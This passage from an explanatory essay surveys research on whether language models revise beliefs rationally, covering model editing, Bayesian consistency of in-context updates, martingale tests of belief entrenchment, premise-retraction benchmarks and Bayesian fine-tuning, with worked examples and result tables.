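- Generality: it also answers correctly when someone rephrases the question or asks about something that depends on the new fact.
- Specificity: its answers about unrelated matters stay exactly the same.

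Reliability resembles the Success postulate of AGM theory, and specificity resembles minimal change. But someone still has to decide which facts depend on the edited one, and the AGM postulates leave the same kind of choice to the believer.

### Does a model have beliefs to revise?

A toaster cannot be irrational, because norms of rationality do not apply to it. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether those norms apply to language models. Storing a great deal of information is not enough to show that a model has beliefs, since a dictionary does the same and nobody thinks it has any.

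Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but point out that this is not enough to make those states beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, rewards only good predictions. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, the model's internal states would be working as they should. Hofweber and colleagues therefore doubt that a model with only this training has beliefs. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth may become a standard for the model's internal states, which would make them beliefs.

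Experimenters often set this dispute aside. *BASIL* (2025), for instance, treats the probability estimates that researchers obtain from a model as its "beliefs". Researchers can test whether these estimates fit Bayes' theorem, but calling a mismatch irrational assumes that the model should follow the theorem.

### Editing one fact

Earlier researchers had described model editing as a kind of belief revision. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that it therefore inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision. They list twelve open problems in three groups:

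- Defining the task: a model's background beliefs affect what it should conclude, an edit can fit many possible worlds, some edits have consequences nobody can work out, edits arrive without a source or context, and keeping beliefs coherent uses computation that an agent may need for other goals.
- Building tests: people struggle to say how far one fact supports another, many test sentences are vague, and tests seldom measure whether an edit can correct a real error.
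- Assuming editable beliefs: a model may simulate many authors instead of having its own views, or may be more like a database than an agent. It may never have learned a way to revise beliefs, and it is unclear how to edit its credences.

The many-worlds problem arises, for example, when an edit makes a model treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and logic alone does not determine which, just as it did not determine why the parcel failed to arrive. The problem with credences arises because a model can express 80% confidence in two ways. It can give an answer a probability of 80%, or it can be certain to produce a sentence saying it is 80% sure. An edit to one may leave the other unchanged.

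Hase and colleagues built an artificial world to get a definite standard for rational revision. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected her probable occupation. They trained a small, 83-million-parameter language model on these sentences until it had memorised over 90% of 100,000 facts. They also fitted an exact Bayesian model to the same sentences, which let them calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each of 5,000 edits.

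Suppose 60% of the graduates of a new school are politicians, compared with 5% at the old school. If an edit raises the probability that a woman went to the new school from 5% to 95%, and she must have gone to one of the two, the probability that she is a politician should rise from about 8% to 57%:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.57

Hase and colleagues edited the language model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights. In the cases where an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, its answers agreed with the Bayesian model this often:

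| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| A related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| A related fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits were reliable and mostly left other subjects unchanged, but they almost never produced the right changes in related beliefs. In one example, the model gave a woman's new university after the edit but did not then rate her as more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer.

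Whether this is a failure of rationality depends on the norm. A graduate of the new university could still be a producer, so the AGM postulates allow a believer to keep that belief, but Bayes' theorem requires her to change her credence in it. The model also failed a test that does not depend on which norm we choose. It became confident of the sentence about the new university but not of the same sentence with "is true" added. It already handled such sentences poorly before the edits, though, so editing was not the only cause. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

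Later tests have found similar weaknesses in other settings. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that QAEdit, a 2025 benchmark, showed that edits can work less well when people ask natural questions, the model answers freely, or developers make many edits in a row. Editing can also change too much. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a method that helped models absorb new knowledge but sometimes led them to apply it where it did not belong.

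### Updating on evidence in the context

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models respond to evidence in their context as their own probabilities require. In one of their examples, a text says "My favourite author is", and the model gives probabilities for William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. The researchers then add the evidence that the speaker prefers "reading social observers" and measure the probabilities again. Separately, they measure how likely the model considers that evidence given each author. They compare two quantities:

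- expected update = log (probability of the evidence given Austen ÷ probability of the evidence given Shakespeare)
- observed update = log odds of Austen over Shakespeare after the evidence − log odds before it

By Bayes' theorem, the two should be equal. Imran and colleagues used 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories to test models from five families, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. Here are the results for three of the families:

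| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models usually had higher correlations, and Imran and colleagues conclude that they update more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But a model that always moved half as far as it should, measured in log odds, would also have a perfect correlation. The slope measures how far the models moved, and it was below 1 for all of them. If Ann updated with the slope of the larger Llama model, a red sky would raise her credence in rain from 0.30 to only about 0.45, instead of 0.63.

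The choice of measure can change the conclusion. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the study found none because it measured the size of the errors instead of a correlation.

A high score also wouldn't show that a model's views about evidence are sensible, because the expected update is calculated from the model's own probabilities. A model that thought social observers much preferred Shakespeare could pass by updating accordingly. And these models had only been pre-trained, so Hofweber and colleagues would doubt that they have beliefs at all.

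A model that updates well on a single piece of evidence may still do worse over a long series. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used a similar correlation in games that last many rounds. The models' updates were roughly Bayesian early on but became less so as the games continued.

### Predicting the next change of mind

Before Ann looks at the sky, her credence in rain is 0.30. She expects a red sky with a probability of 0.38, which would raise her credence to 0.63, and any other sky with a probability of 0.62, which would lower it to 0.10. Her average new credence is

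0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30

so she cannot expect to move in either direction. If she could, she should already have moved. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this property to test models while they reasoned. The models answered forecasting questions, debated contentious opinions from an internet forum, and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. A second model read each step of the reasoning and scored how strongly it supported a claim, from 0 to 1. The martingale score is the slope of a line that predicts the next change in belief from the current belief, and it should be zero. A positive score means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger and weak ones weaker, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

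The researchers tested six models released in 2024 or 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three kinds of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. At a score of 0.1, a model that starts with a belief of 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another will, on average, shift 0.05 further upwards on the first question than on the second with each step. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

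A person could fail this test while following Bayes' theorem perfectly. Suppose Ann starts with a credence of 0.3 in rain in a town where it rains on 10% of days, and 0.7 in another where it rains on 90%. If she conditionalises on the colour of the sky each morning, her credence will fall to 0.24 on average in the first town and rise to 0.76 in the second. Her martingale score is about 0.32, higher than any of the models' scores, because her initial credences were too cautious. She expected her credence to stay the same on average in each town, but the researchers would average over what actually happened.

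He and colleagues have some evidence that the problem is more serious than caution. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero tended to make less accurate predictions, whereas Ann's updates bring her closer to the truth. Noise in the second model's ratings is also unlikely to explain the positive scores. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that the test does not correct for such noise, but random errors should push the score below zero, because if a rating is too high by chance, the next change will look like a fall.

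The norm fits this experiment less well than it fits Ann's red sky. The models received no new evidence between steps, so an ideal Bayesian would not have changed its mind. But a limited reasoner can learn by thinking, and if she can easily predict where her reasoning will lead, she should take that into account now. However, predicting it may take as much effort as doing the reasoning.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a different martingale test in *From Drift to Coherence*. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient, since some runs could drift predictably upwards while others drift downwards.

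### Adding and removing premises

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests something closer to the postulates of belief revision. A model reads some premises and says whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. Dhanda then adds support for the conclusion, adds a fact that defeats it, removes its support or adds something irrelevant, and asks again. If the premises were those about the woman waiting for her parcel, a model should first answer "true" to the conclusion that the parcel will arrive by Thursday. If Dhanda then removed the premise that it left on Monday, the model should answer "uncertain".

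| Model | Right at first | Right after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Phi-4-mini | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Qwen3-1.7B was right every time Dhanda added support, and wrong every time he removed support or added a defeating fact. The smallest model improved only because it answered "uncertain" to everything after the change. The samples and models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger systems of 2026. But they show that a model can draw a conclusion and then fail to withdraw it.

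Keeping a conclusion that has lost its support is an error under the foundations theory, but not always under the coherence theory. The foundations theory suits Dhanda's task better, because the task is to judge what the premises support. When someone talking with a model withdraws one of several reasons for a claim, it is less obvious what the model should conclude.

Researchers disagree about whether revisions that break the AGM postulates are always irrational. *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) treats real-life revisions that break them as simply irrational. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner who always makes the smallest possible change cannot learn everything that less conservative learners can, though it shows that such a learner can still succeed in a wide range of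 situations. In other situations, a model that changed its beliefs more than minimal revision permits might learn better.

### Training a model to update

Developers can also choose a norm and train a model to meet it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature one of five weights, so there are at most 625 sets of preferences, few enough for a program to calculate the exact Bayesian answer.

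One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another learned from the user's true choices. On new examples, the first matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model did little better than chance. The recommendations may be easier to learn from because they always follow from the evidence so far, which is often not enough to determine the user's true choice.

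When the Bayesian-trained model's answer differed from the program's, it was usually the program's second choice. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to its accuracy, as Bayes' theorem requires.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined how the models produced these answers. They fitted simple formulas that estimate, from a network's internal activity, what it represents about the user's preferences. The formulas worked better on the Bayesian-trained model, but a network can represent a preference without using it to make recommendations. The researchers therefore altered the activity to represent a different preference, such as a strong dislike of high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 and the other model scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

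The researchers also put each model's estimated beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors probably came from its beliefs rather than from how it used them. The other model improved from 69% to 78%, which suggests it had not been using some of what it represented.

Under Bayes' theorem, an agent can reach the same credence by updating after every round or by recalculating from all the evidence each time. When Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked information flow in the network so that it could only update round by round, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they let it use only the route that gathers all the evidence at once, agreement fell to 68%. The model therefore seems closer to the second method, though neither describes it fully. Hedden would not object to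 a model that used the second method, since its credence would depend on its current evidence, not on its credence a round earlier.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that a network can match Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks even if training does not change its weights by conditionalisation. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers are close enough to the Bayesian answers it is trained on, but nothing guarantees that they will be close on other examples. A representation theorem in AGM theory covers every belief set and every piece of news, whereas the flight experiments cover one task with a few hundred possible preferences. Tsvilodub and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the pattern holds for other tasks.
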